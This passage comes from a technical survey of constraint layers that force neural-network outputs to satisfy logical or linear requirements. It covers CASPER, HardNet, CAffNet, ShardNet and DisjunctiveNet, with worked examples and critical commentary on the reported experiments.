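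In the ablations, adding CASPER only after ordinary training made 78.3% of routes optimal on small maps and 11.5% on large ones, almost as many as training through it. Training through the layer without the regulariser gave 77.5% and 11.0%. The lost gradients would produce this pattern, but the differences on the large maps are within the variation between runs.

The low share of optimal routes on large maps seems to come from the network's scores. The researchers trained another version that predicts a separate position for each step. With a limit of 80 steps, 94% of its walks had no loops before loop removal, but only 7.0% were optimal. An exact search with the same network's scores, limited to routes that move only right or down, found the optimal route on 6.3% of maps.

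The comparison's limit of five seconds per example is reasonable for training, since one round on 10,000 maps at that speed would take almost 14 hours. It is less relevant to someone who wants to add a layer to a finished network and can wait a few seconds for each answer. The comparison also leaves out systems that predict the cost of each tile and then run a standard shortest-path algorithm. Konathala and colleagues call these systems a strong alternative that addresses a different version of the task, but they would be the obvious systems to compare against for someone who only wants good routes.

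### Adding handwritten digits

In the second task, the network reads between 2 and 1,024 handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The requirement is that the predicted digits add up to the predicted sum. There were 5,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for each length. All the exact rivals finished with two digits but timed out with 16 or more. CASPER and CTSketch completed every length, with these shares of correct sums and times per training round:

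| Digits | CASPER, correct | CTSketch, correct | CASPER, time | CTSketch, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.9% | 95.0% | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |
| 16 | 84.5% | 82.4% | 5.9 s | 4.2 s |
| 64 | 52.9% | 51.7% | 17.5 s | 14.9 s |
| 256 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 62.3 s | 60.9 s |
| 1,024 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 240.3 s | 239.2 s |

A third system, A-NeSI, trains a neural network to estimate the probabilities. It also reached 1,024 digits but took 996 seconds per round and got 2.0% of the sums right. With two digits, CCN+, SPL, DeepProbLog and DeepSoftLog were slightly more accurate than CASPER.

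CASPER's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits, which is impressive for an exact method. But the digit-addition task doesn't really need a constraint layer. CTSketch, Scallop, DeepSoftLog and DeepProbLog classify the digits and then add them, so their digits and sums always agree. CASPER instead corrects a separate network component that predicts the sum.

In the ablation with 16 digits, the network without CASPER got 98.8% of individual digits right but guessed only 4.3% of sums correctly. Adding CASPER after training raised the share of correct sums to 84.0%, and training through it gave 85.8%. At 98.8% per digit, all 16 digits are right about 82% of the time, so adding the predicted digits with ordinary arithmetic would bring most of the same gain. With 64 digits, training through CASPER did slightly worse than adding it after training.

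The researchers also replaced CASPER's approximate formula with cvxpy, a general optimisation package. Accuracy was similar, but each round with 256 digits took 815 seconds, compared with 62 for the formula, and cvxpy timed out with 1,024 digits. They conclude that CASPER needs the approximation to scale, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because cvxpy is a general solver and ran on an ordinary processor. Their paper describes a much faster exact method based on sorting but doesn't report its running time.

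In a harder version, the network must add two long numbers. CASPER was the only exact method to finish with numbers of four digits or more. With 15-digit numbers, CASPER got 73.7% right, but DeepSoftLog and A-NeSI were more accurate, at 77.8% and 76.9%. With 100-digit numbers, DeepSoftLog got 28.0% right and CASPER 13.8%. Konathala and colleagues explain that DeepSoftLog uses a hand-designed procedure for carrying digits. With 256-digit numbers, DeepSoftLog timed out and CASPER got 0.6% right.

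### Sudoku

The Sudoku experiment used 10,000 puzzles with handwritten hints, about 36 per board. One network reads the hints and a second fills in the board. CASPER then corrects the board, a third network blanks out cells that look unreliable, and a conventional logic program completes the puzzle. CTSketch and A-NeSI served as comparisons in the same pipeline.

| Method | Correct boards before the logic program | Correct boards at the end |
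|---|---|---|
| A-NeSI | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| CTSketch | 25.2% | 81.0% |
| CASPER | 66.0% | 84.7% |

The logic program removes most of CASPER's lead over CTSketch. When a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, filled in the boards, the final results were even closer, at 81.8% for CASPER and 80.0% for CTSketch.

CASPER doesn't guarantee a valid Sudoku board here. Compiling the rules for all 81 cells together is infeasible, so the researchers apply the layer separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, whose nine cells must all differ. The theorem covers only one of these groups at a time, and a correction that removes a duplicate from a row can create one in a column.

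### How much depends on the encoding

Konathala and colleagues describe CASPER as needing no problem-specific engineering beyond specifying the requirements, but that specification could itself take work. They had to rewrite routes as walks and remove impossible positions, process long additions one carry at a time, and divide the Sudoku rules into groups. Ahmed and colleagues also seem to have needed expert help to compile the Warcraft requirement for their SPL, since they thank Arthur Choi for discussions about it.

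A better encoding can also help a method that seems unable to scale. Ledaguenel and colleagues recall that one research group reported serious scaling problems with exact methods for adding handwritten numbers, but others later found an encoding for which the computation grows only in proportion to the number of digits. The walk encoding might do the same for SPLs. A walk with numbered steps cannot return to an earlier step, so it is a route through a network without cycles. Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that such routes have compact circuits. The SPL's timeout is therefore evidence about one implementation under one time limit, and a different compiler might do better.

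The final table compares the costs of the methods so far, along with solver repair. The letters have the same meanings as in the bound above, and the exponential entries are worst cases:

| Method | Requirements | One-time compilation | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-HMCNN | Class hierarchies | A table with n² entries | One pass over the table |
| CCN(h) | Stratified rules that add labels | Combining the rules on each level, which can multiply them | One parallel step per level |
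| CCN+ | Any clauses about yes-or-no labels | Exponential in the conflict width | At most one step per label, with work that grows with the compiled clauses |
| SPL | Any logical formula about yes-or-no labels | Exponential in the treewidth | Proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes |
| CASPER | Any clauses about outputs with a finite list of values | (r + n) · k^(w + 1) | At most one step per output, with work that grows with the compiled clauses |
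| Solver repair | Whatever the solver accepts | None | Exponential with known methods |

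## How are linear requirements on numerical outputs enforced?

Suppose a network generates a synthetic patient record with a maximum haemoglobin reading of 12 grams per decilitre and a minimum of 14. The maximum must be at least as high as the minimum, so a constraint layer can lower the minimum to 12, raise the maximum to 14, or project the pair onto the nearest valid pair, 13 and 13. All three corrections satisfy the requirement, but the choice can affect the diagnosis, since by the usual threshold of 13 for men, a man is anaemic at 12 but not at 14.

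The requirement that the maximum be at least the minimum is a linear inequality, in which a sum of the outputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, plus a constant must be at least 0. Here the weights are 1 for the maximum and −1 for the minimum, and the constant is 0. An equation can be written as two inequalities. The outputs that satisfy any collection of linear inequalities form a convex set, which means the straight line between two valid outputs contains only valid outputs.

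### Setting one column at a time

*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) presents a layer for networks that generate rows of a table. Like CCN+, it follows a variable ordering. Compilation eliminates the columns from last to first, and the layer then sets their values from first to last.

To eliminate a column, compilation pairs each inequality where the column has a positive weight with each one where it has a negative weight. It scales the two inequalities in each pair so that the column cancels, then adds them. For example, three times "6 − x − 2z ≥ 0" plus twice "3z − y ≥ 0" gives "18 − 3x − 2y ≥ 0", which does not contain z.

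Suppose the patient record also has an average reading, which must lie between the minimum and the maximum. The layer sets the minimum first, then the maximum, then the average, and their raw values are 14, 12 and 13. Neither inequality links the minimum directly to the maximum, so without compilation the layer would keep 14 and 12, and no average can be both at least 14 and at most 12. Compilation eliminates the average from the two inequalities, which gives "maximum − minimum ≥ 0". The layer therefore raises the maximum to 14 and then the average to 14.

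The inequalities and the values already set give each column a lower and an upper bound, and the layer clamps the raw value between them with the same formula as CCN+. If an inequality is strict, as in "greater than 5", the layer clamps to a value slightly inside the bound.

Stoian and colleagues prove that every row the layer outputs satisfies the requirements and that the layer leaves valid rows unchanged. They also prove that, unless a strict inequality prevents it, no other valid row is at least as close to the raw row in every column. This condition is weak, since setting both haemoglobin readings to 12, 13 or 14 would meet it. Swapping the readings would not, because that changes each by 2, while setting both to 13 changes each by only 1. Yet swapping would be the right repair if the network had put the readings in the wrong columns.

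### Tests on synthetic tables

The researchers tested five generators on six datasets. WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN each train a network to produce rows that a second network can't tell from real ones. TVAE compresses rows and reconstructs them, and GOGGLE learns a graph of the relations between columns. Without the layer, these were the lowest and highest violation rates among the five:

| Dataset | Columns | Requirements | Lowest | Highest |
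|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses (phishing) | 64 | 8 | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| Intensive-care patients | 109 | 31 | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Loans | 29 | 4 | 3.9% | 100% |
| Credit lines | 24 | 7 | 41.6% | 57.0% |
| Defects in steel plates | 28 | 4 | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| News articles | 60 | 5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |

With the layer, every rate was zero.

In about 60% of the real intensive-care records, the maximum and minimum haemoglobin readings are equal or nearly equal, probably because the hospital took only one reading. This helps explain the violation rates, because a generator that makes a small error in a random direction will put the maximum below the minimum on about half of such records. Each row must also satisfy 31 requirements in total, and the average row broke between three and seven of them.

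Clamping puts each repaired value on a boundary, which suits data that often lies near one. In the steel dataset, 68% of real rows lie in a narrow band along the boundary of one requirement. The generators put 17% of their rows there on average without the layer, and 64% with it. If real data rarely touched the boundary, the same clamping would create a cluster that the real data doesn't have.

To measure usefulness, the researchers trained ordinary classifiers on the synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives averages over the five classification datasets:

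| Generator | No layer | Layer added after training | Trained through the layer, random ordering | Trained through the layer, selected ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.453 | 0.483 |
| TableGAN | 0.330 | 0.328 | 0.346 | 0.375 |
| CTGAN | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.516 |
| TVAE | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.487 | 0.507 |
| GOGGLE | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.384 | 0.409 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.429 | 0.436 | 0.458 |

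Stoian and colleagues quote the rise from 0.430 to 0.458 in the PiShield paper, but it depends heavily on the ordering. With a random ordering, three of the five generators did worse than without the layer, and the average gain shrank to 0.006. The two better orderings start with the columns that the unconstrained generator reproduces most faithfully. One judges this by comparing the correlations between columns in real and synthetic data, and the other by comparing estimated distributions. Using one of them for every dataset gives an average of 0.452 or 0.449, respectively. The remaining gain comes from selecting an ordering separately for each generator and dataset, an extra setting that the unconstrained generators didn't have.

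The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish synthetic rows from real ones. The classifiers' average F1 score fell only from 0.910 to 0.900, so the valid rows were still easy to recognise as synthetic.

Elimination can produce exponentially many inequalities in the worst case, but it didn't in these tests. The 31 intensive-care requirements each involve a separate pair of columns, so elimination had no inequalities to combine. Generating 1,000 rows took at most 0.03 seconds longer with the layer in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and 0.27 seconds longer in the other.

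### Projection onto one inequality

Projection treats all the outputs together and needs no ordering. The requirement has the form a · y ≤ b, where a · y is a weighted sum of the outputs. If the raw output f meets the requirement, the layer keeps it. Otherwise the layer replaces f with the nearest valid point z, which lies on the boundary, where a · z = b.

The vector a is perpendicular to this boundary. Any sideways movement would add distance without reducing the violation, so the shortest way back has the form z = f − t·a. Substituting this into a · z = b gives t = (a · f − b)/‖a‖², where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared weights. One formula covers both cases:

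projection of f = f − a · max(0, a · f − b)/‖a‖²

For the haemoglobin readings, f is (12, 14), a is (−1, 1) and b is 0. The violation is 2 and ‖a‖² is 2, so t is 1 and the result is (13, 13).

Which point is nearest depends on the units. If the record gives the minimum in grams per litre, the raw values are 12 and 140, and the requirement becomes 10 × maximum ≥ minimum. The formula then gives about 13.98 and 139.8, so both readings are close to 14 grams per decilitre. The same change in the minimum counts as ten times the distance it did before, so the layer mostly changes the maximum. Developers therefore need to scale the outputs sensibly before they project.

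Projection also removes information from the gradient, much as CASPER's averaging does. When the raw maximum is below the raw minimum, projection sets both final readings to the average of the raw values, so the loss can move that average but can't push the raw values apart. With clamping in the same case, if the layer sets the maximum first, both final readings equal the raw maximum, and the raw minimum gets no gradient.

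### Several inequalities at once

Suppose the maximum must also be at most 12. Projecting 12 and 14 onto the first requirement gives 13 and 13, which breaks the second. Projecting 13 and 13 onto the second gives 12 and 13, which breaks the first. Each further round halves the gap between the two numbers, so they approach 12 and 12, the nearest valid pair, but never reach it.

*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that repeat such steps and proposes one that also handles curved requirements. Under certain conditions, repeating the steps makes the violation as small as the developer wants, but a fixed number of steps generally doesn't reduce it to exactly zero.

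The projection to the nearest valid point depends on which inequalities are binding, meaning that they hold with equality at that point. With m inequalities there can be up to 2ᵐ combinations, so one formula is not enough. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) notes that the projection has no general closed form (a formula that needs no search) for more than one inequality.

An optimisation layer instead runs a solver for every raw output:

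minimise ‖z − f‖² subject to A z ≤ b

Each row of the matrix A contains the weights of one inequality, and b contains the limits. The nearest point in a closed convex set is unique, so the layer's output is well defined. Amos and Kolter introduced OptNet, a layer of this kind for linear requirements, in 2017. Agrawal and colleagues published a version for more general convex problems in 2019.

Training needs to know how the solution z responds to a small change in f. The program could differentiate every step of the solver, but implicit differentiation is usually cheaper. Let A_S and b_S contain only the binding inequalities, leaving out any that follow from the others. For almost every raw output, a small enough change leaves the same inequalities binding. Close to f, the layer therefore behaves like a projection onto the equations A_S z = b_S, which does have a formula:

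z = f − A_Sᵀ (A_S A_Sᵀ)⁻¹ (A_S f − b_S)

The projection's derivative with respect to f is I − A_Sᵀ (A_S A_Sᵀ)⁻¹ A_S, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the loss gradient by this matrix removes every component perpendicular to a binding boundary and keeps the rest.

At a corner of the feasible set, no gradient from the output reaches the network. In the example with the limit of 12, both inequalities are binding, so slightly different raw values, such as 12.1 and 13.9, still give 12 and 12. For the network to learn from this example, the loss needs another term, such as a regulariser like CASPER's.

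### HardNet

Min and Azizan's layer, HardNet-Aff, needs no solver because it does not have to find the nearest point that meets the requirements. It accepts requirements of the form l ≤ A y ≤ u, where the weights A and the limits l and u can all depend on the input. For example, a robot's permitted speed may depend on its distance from an obstacle. Stoian and colleagues' layer would have to repeat the elimination for each input if the weights changed, but one elimination would be enough if only the limits changed, because the multipliers depend only on the weights.

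HardNet computes:

final output = f + A⁺ [max(0, l − A f) − max(0, A f − u)]

A⁺ = Aᵀ(A Aᵀ)⁻¹

The brackets contain the correction for each row, which is zero if f already satisfies that row. Since A A⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying the final output by A gives A f plus these corrections. Every row therefore ends up within its limits, and correcting one row doesn't affect the others.

The inverse exists only if A has full row rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. A can therefore have at most as many rows as there are outputs, though each row can have both a lower and an upper limit.

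Because HardNet keeps the value of every satisfied row, a requirement can change the answer even when it isn't close to being violated. Suppose the network predicts a maximum of 12 and a minimum of 14. If the only requirement is "maximum ≥ minimum", HardNet changes both to 13. Adding "maximum ≤ 20" makes it keep the maximum at 12 and lower the minimum to 12. Adding "minimum ≥ 5" instead makes it keep the minimum at 14 and raise the maximum to 14. With both additions, there are three rows for two outputs, and the guarantee no longer applies.

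In one of Min and Azizan's experiments, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. They compared HardNet with a plain network, a soft penalty and DC3, which fills in some variables from the equations and reduces the remaining violations step by step. Lower objective values are better:

| Method | Objective | Equations broken, of 50 | Test time |
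|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 ms |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 50 | 0.32 ms |
| Soft penalty | −13.13 | 50 | 0.37 ms |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 9.61 ms |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 6.69 ms |

The plain network scored better than the solver only because its answers were invalid. HardNet came within about 1% of the solver's result in less than a hundredth of the time. Training HardNet took 22 minutes, compared with just over one minute for the plain network and an hour for DC3.

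In another experiment, the networks learned a curve on the interval from −2 to 2 from 50 training points between −1.2 and 1.2. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the plain network and 1.15 for DC3. The requirements also applied where there were no training points, so HardNet had information about the curve that the examples didn't contain.

The third experiment simulated a wheeled robot that had to avoid two obstacles. HardNet met every safety requirement with an objective value of 519 (lower is better), compared with 948 for a standard safety controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step. The soft penalty and DC3 achieved values of about 480, but both broke the requirements.

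### CAffNet

*CAffNet* removes the limit on the number of inequalities and the condition on their rank. If the raw output is valid, the layer returns it. Otherwise it works as follows:

1. List every combination of inequalities that contains no more inequalities than there are outputs.
2. For each combination, treat its inequalities as equations and project the raw output onto them. This gives one candidate.
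3. Move the candidate along the boundary by an amount that a second network has learned.
4. Discard all candidates that break any requirement, and return the remaining one that is closest to the raw output.

If the feasible set isn't empty, at least one candidate is valid. If the set has a corner, one combination of equations describes only that point, so its candidate is valid. If the set has no corners, it contains an entire line or plane described by one of the combinations, so any candidate on it is valid.

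When the second network outputs zero, this procedure finds the exact projection by exhaustive search. Otherwise, the network can learn which repair is most useful. For the readings of 12 and 14, it could shift the candidate from 13 and 13 to 12 and 12, or to 14 and 14.

The shift can make the output jump. If the second network adds 1 to both readings, a valid raw pair of 13 and 13 stays unchanged, but a raw minimum of 13.01 produces about 14 and 14. The CAffNet paper acknowledges that jumps can occur, attributes them to ties between candidates, and refers to a separate proof that a robot can still remain safe.

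The main obstacle is the number of combinations of inequalities. With 5 outputs and 11 inequalities, there are 1,023. HardNet's problem with 100 variables would have about 10⁴⁵, because CAffNet counts each equation as two inequalities. CAffNet-Lite reduces the 1,023 combinations to 473 by considering only single inequalities and the largest combinations, which is enough for the guarantee if the feasible set has corners.

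The paper's optimisation test used problems with 5 variables, 5 inequalities and 3 equations:

| Method | Objective | Equations broken | Time for 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −0.349 | 0% | 25.7 s |
| Soft penalty | −0.176 | 100% | 0.001 s |
| HardNet's formula with a soft penalty | −0.318 | 99.98% | 0.002 s |
| CAffNet, ordinary network | −0.343 | 0% | 1.30 s |
| CAffNet-Lite, ordinary network | −0.343 | 0% | 0.71 s |
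| CAffNet, transformer | −0.158 | 0% | 1.30 s |

HardNet's theorem doesn't cover its failures here, because eight rows for five outputs violate the theorem's rank condition. All three of the paper's experiments violate this condition by design. In the curve-fitting test, two lower and two upper limits apply to a single output. Using the larger of the lower limits and the smaller of the upper limits would leave one row and restore HardNet's guarantee. CAffNet's transformer had the lowest error on that test, 0.0012 compared with 0.0037 for HardNet's formula, but the ranking is uncertain because HardNet's standard deviation over five runs was 0.0063.

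In the final test, a simulated robot had to pass three obstacles. With CAffNet it arrived near the goal without a collision, while the soft penalty and HardNet's formula both led to collisions. With the CAffNet layer added only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle, which is the clearest evidence in these experiments for training with the layer in place.

### What universal approximation promises

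A layer that always returned 12 and 12 would satisfy the haemoglobin requirement but be useless. Universal approximation theorems rule out this kind of failure for HardNet and CAffNet. If a continuous function always satisfies the requirements, some network with the layer can approximate it as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. The requirements must have a solution for every input and vary continuously with the input, and HardNet also needs its rank condition.

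The proof for HardNet starts from the standard theorem that a large enough network without the layer can approximate the target function. Because the target already satisfies the requirements, adding the layer can increase the network's error by at most a fixed factor. If the factor is 10 and the desired error is 0.01, a plain network with an error of 0.001 is accurate enough. The bound on this factor grows as the rows of A become closer to linearly dependent. For exact projection onto a convex set, the factor is 1.

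The published proof for CAffNet assumes without justification that a particular candidate near the target is valid. The theorem still holds, because the second network can always output zero, in which case the exact projection is among the valid candidates.

These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not how large the network must be, how many examples it needs, or whether training will find the weights. For example, the theorem covers both full CAffNet models in the optimisation test, and both satisfied every requirement, but the ordinary network nearly matched the solver's objective value while the transformer achieved less than half of it.

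## What happens when the allowed region is split or curved?

Suppose a network predicts one number, y, and the requirement is "y is at most 1 or at least 3". The permitted values form two separate pieces. If a layer projects each forbidden value onto the nearest permitted one, 1.9 becomes 1 and 2.1 becomes 3, so a difference of 0.2 between the raw outputs becomes a difference of 2. Projection onto a convex region never moves two points further apart.

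### Why the output has to jump

Let g(x) be the final output for input x, after the layer. Assume that the inputs form a connected domain, in which a continuous path of inputs joins any two of them. Images whose pixels can have any brightness between 0 and 1 are an example. If g is continuous and always satisfies the requirement, it can use only one of the two pieces:

- Suppose g used both, so that g(a) ≤ 1 for some input a and g(b) ≥ 3 for some input b.
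- Along a path from a to b, the output would change continuously from at most 1 to at least 3.
- By the intermediate value theorem, it would equal 2 somewhere on the path, and 2 is forbidden.

An ordinary network is continuous, so if a system's outputs use both pieces of the allowed region, the layer must introduce a jump between them. The jump is at least as wide as the gap, so however well the network is trained, some almost identical inputs will produce outputs at least 2 apart. This argument doesn't apply if the input domain has separate parts. For example, if one input is a yes-or-no switch, the output can use one piece for "yes" and the other for "no" without a jump.

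A jump can be appropriate, since a robot facing an obstacle has to pass it on one side or the other, but it makes training harder. If the raw output is 1.9 and the correct answer is 3.5, nearest-point correction returns 1, and small changes to the raw output don't change that result. The gradient is therefore zero, and the network gets no signal that it is on the wrong side of the gap.

### MultiplexNet

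Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues introduced MultiplexNet in 2022. It gives each alternative its own output transformation and learns which alternative to select. For the requirement above, the two transformations could be:

y₁ = 1 − ln(1 + eᵘ)

y₂ = 3 + ln(1 + eᵛ)

Here u and v are raw outputs. The logarithms are always positive, so y₁ is below 1 and y₂ is above 3. Another part of the network gives each alternative a probability.

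Suppose u and v are both 0, so y₁ is about 0.31 and y₂ is about 3.69, and their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The system returns 3.69, the more probable value. It must not return the weighted average, about 2.7, because that falls in the gap. During training, it can still average the losses of the two alternatives. If the correct answer is 0.5, the second alternative has a much larger loss. Training therefore shifts probability to the first, which is how the network can learn to switch from one piece of the region to the other.

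Pal and Li (2026) note in *DisjunctiveNet* that MultiplexNet can't represent requirements that depend on the input, and their comparison doesn't list it as handling general linear inequalities. The requirements also have to be written as a list of complete alternatives, and ten requirements with two options each can produce 1,024 alternatives.

### The Disjunctive Refinement Layer

Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, extended the earlier layer for synthetic tables to linear inequalities combined in any way with "and", "or" and "not". Their House dataset shows why a table might need this. A house in zip code 98004 or 98005 must cost more than $400,000, and one in 98006 to 98008 more than $225,000. Houses at $200,000 are allowed in 98003 and 98009, but the midpoint between them is a $200,000 house in 98006, which is forbidden. The valid rows therefore don't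 form a convex set, so linear inequalities joined only by "and" can't describe them.

The layer again sets the columns one at a time, in a fixed variable ordering. Suppose a row contains a lower limit, an upper limit and y, in that order, with these requirements:

- y ≥ lower
- y ≤ upper
- y ≤ 1, or y ≥ 3

Compilation eliminates y by pairing lower and upper bounds as before, but it now carries along the other parts of each clause:

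1. "y ≥ lower" and "y ≤ upper" give "lower ≤ upper".
2. "y ≥ lower" and "y ≤ 1, or y ≥ 3" give "lower ≤ 1, or y ≥ 3".
3. This new clause and "y ≤ upper" give "lower ≤ 1, or upper ≥ 3".

The last clause means that if the lower limit is above 1, y must be in the upper piece, so the upper limit must be at least 3. Eliminating the upper limit adds no constraints, because the remaining clauses only bound it from below.

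Suppose the raw lower limit is 1.5, the raw upper limit is 2.5 and the raw y is 2.1. The layer keeps the lower limit, but the derived clause forces it to raise the upper limit to 3, so y can only be 3. If the raw limits are 0.5 and 3.5, y can lie between 0.5 and 1 or between 3 and 3.5. The layer moves a y that falls between these two ranges to the nearest boundary, so 1.9 becomes 1 and 2.1 becomes 3.

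Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the output satisfies every requirement for any raw row and any variable ordering, as long as the requirements don't contradict one another. They also prove that the layer changes each column as little as possible, given the values it has already set. The whole row can still change far more than necessary. With raw values of 1.1, 2 and 1.2, the layer keeps 1.1, so it must raise the other two values to 3, a total change of 2.8. Lowering the first and last values to 1 would also satisfy the requirements, with a total change of 0.3. An exact solver such as the one Buleshnyi and colleagues use for numerical outputs would find this repair.

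As before, compilation can produce very many clauses. The published tests use the same requirements for every row, but Pal and Li list the layer as able to handle requirements that depend on the input. One way would be to put the input features first in the ordering and never change them. The requirements would then have to be linear in those features too, and every input would need at least one permitted output.

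### Results on tables

The experiments used the same five generators as the earlier study and five datasets, four for classification and one (House) for predicting a number. Without a layer, more than half the rows broke a requirement in 13 of the 25 combinations of generator and dataset. On House, every row from every generator broke at least one. The earlier layer, which enforced only the plain linear inequalities, reduced the share of rows that broke a requirement in most combinations, but the share was still at least 50% in five. With the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, it was zero in all 25.

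The researchers measured usefulness as in the earlier study. They also tried rejection, which discards invalid rows and generates new ones until there are enough. These are the F1 scores averaged over the four classification datasets:

| Generator | No correction | Rejection | Disjunctive Refinement Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| TableGAN | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CTGAN | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
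| TVAE | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| GOGGLE | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The layer improved the F1 score in 19 of the 20 comparisons, while rejection lowered it in 17. Generating 1,000 rows took 0.10 to 0.22 seconds with the layer and 0.37 to 1.54 seconds with rejection, except on the House dataset, where rejection failed to produce the rows within 24 hours.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the "or" rules. The new layer had a better F1 score than the earlier linear layer in 13 of 20 cases and a better area under the ROC curve, another measure of classification accuracy, in 11. Only the difference in F1 was statistically significant. The stronger argument for the new layer is that it guarantees valid rows, while the linear layer left many invalid ones.

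### ShardNet

Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, describe a layer for robot controllers whose permitted region is a union of polyhedra. A polyhedron is a region described by linear inequalities that must all hold. The layer works in three steps:

1. An ordinary network proposes an output.
2. A classifier estimates the distance from the proposal to each polyhedron. The layer replaces the estimate with 0 if the proposal is already inside that polyhedron, replaces it with 1 if the polyhedron is empty for the current input, and otherwise rescales it to a number strictly between 0 and 1.
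3. The layer projects the proposal onto the polyhedron with the smallest number, using the optimisation-based version of HardNet.

For a proposal of 1.9, a well-trained classifier would select "at most 1", and the layer would return 1. A bad classifier might select "at least 3", and the layer would return 3, which is still valid but further from the proposal than necessary. The guarantee therefore holds however poor the classifier is. It requires only that the solver projects correctly and that at least one polyhedron is non-empty for every input, since the inequalities can depend on the input.

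Calculating the exact distances would require solving one optimisation problem per polyhedron, whereas with the classifier the layer solves only one projection per prediction.

ShardNet was tested on a simulated object that moves along a line. The controller sees the object's position and velocity and sets its acceleration. In the main test, the safe combinations of position and velocity formed two polyhedra, and the network had to imitate a given controller while keeping the object within them. Ordinary training copied that controller almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.000008, but broke the safety requirement. A method that retrains an unsafe network until it is safe had a final loss of 0.8. ShardNet was safe before training began and had a final loss of 0.3. Part of this advantage may come from its size, since ShardNet added a classifier with two layers of 20 neurons to a basic network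 with only three hidden neurons.

A harder test used regions learned by another neural network, each made up of 5,325 to 13,251 polyhedra. The researchers ran ShardNet from 3,000 starting points for ten time steps each. On the two regions they had formally verified, it never broke a requirement. On an unverified region, 0.667% of the runs became unsafe, and 0.167% reached a state with no permitted action. These failures don't contradict the theorem, which applies only if the region is actually safe and the controller can always stay inside it.

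Stoian and Giunchiglia's layer enforced unions of polyhedra in 2025, and MultiplexNet enforced a narrower class of alternatives before that. Both predate ShardNet, which Chung and Kousik describe as the first architecture, to their knowledge, that can be trained under hard requirements of this non-convex kind.

### DisjunctiveNet

Pal and Li's layer chooses the piece and the output together, by minimising the sum of the absolute changes to all outputs. In the example with raw values of 1.1, 2 and 1.2, it would find the repair with a total change of 0.3.

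Fast, differentiable solvers need a convex region. The smallest convex region that contains both "at most 1" and "at least 3" also contains the gap between them, so using it would make the requirement useless. Pal and Li therefore describe each candidate by two numbers, its value and its distance from the raw output, before they make the region convex.

For a raw output of 1.9, the best candidate in the lower piece is (1, 0.9) and the best in the upper piece is (3, 1.1), where the second coordinate is the distance from the raw output. Making the region convex also allows mixtures of the two. An equal mixture, (2, 1.0), lies in the gap, but its distance coordinate is larger than 0.9. The solver minimises this coordinate, so it returns 1.

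If the raw output is exactly 2, the best candidates are (1, 1) and (3, 1), and every mixture of them also has a distance of 1, so a solver could return the forbidden value 2. The guarantee therefore requires a solver that always returns a corner of the region, as the simplex method does, because the only tied corners are the two valid answers.

With several rules, the output can depend on whether the layer makes the region convex before or after combining the rules. Suppose a second rule requires y to be at most 1.5 or at least 4, and the raw output is 2.2. The nearest value that satisfies both rules is 1. If the layer makes each rule's region convex separately and then combines the regions, the solver returns 2.125, which breaks both rules. This version, which Pal and Li call CNF, doesn't guarantee that the output satisfies the rules. The DNF version lists every combination of alternatives,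 discards the impossible ones, makes the rest convex together, and returns 1.

The DNF version makes the optimisation problem larger, because the number of combinations can double with each additional two-way rule. In an artificial test with ten active rules, the DNF problem had 7,174 variables and took 0.92 seconds, while the CNF problem had 143 variables and took 0.008 seconds. A developer can also apply the DNF treatment to only some of the rules, which gives a result between the two but no general guarantee.

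When a rule applies and what limits it sets can both depend on the input. The guarantee needs the DNF version, a suitable solver, bounded outputs, and active rules that don't contradict one another. In their experiment on cell types, Pal and Li switched off the layer for inputs with contradictory rules, so the raw output passed through unchanged.

### Cooling systems and blood cells

One test simulated a cooling system with seven rules. In hot weather, for instance, either the chiller had to run at 0.45 or more or the fan at 0.75 or more. The DNF version satisfied the rules on every test example, including a set with hotter weather and more frequent maintenance than the training data. It also predicted the correct settings much more accurately than an ordinary network or a soft penalty. But the task favours methods that use the rules, because the researchers generated the correct settings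 with a program that followed them. The DNF version took 29 milliseconds per prediction, compared with less than a microsecond for the ordinary network.

The other test used real data, 2,604 blood cells of eight types. The rules came from marker genes, which are typically active in particular cell types. If a marker gene was active enough, at least one of the associated types had to receive a sufficiently high probability. The table shows the average F1 score across cell types and the share of cells that satisfied their rules:

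| Training cells | F1, ordinary network | F1, DNF | Rules satisfied, ordinary network | Rules satisfied, DNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.232 | 0.326 | 10.5% | 90.8% |
| 117 | 0.559 | 0.584 | 48.7% | 94.8% |
| 469 | 0.709 | 0.666 | 74.2% | 88.2% |

The layer helped when there were few training cells and hurt slightly when there were more, although the scores varied a lot between the three runs.

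The rates in the last column contradict Pal and Li's claim of perfect rule satisfaction on real data. A figure caption gives 100% for this test, but their detailed results never exceed 95.1%. Cells with contradictory rules can't fully explain the gap, because a baseline that ignores the network and picks any answer the rules allow satisfied them for 98% of cells, so at least that many had valid answers. The theorem may still be correct, but either the program did not meet the theorem's conditions in this experiment or the reported measurements are wrong.

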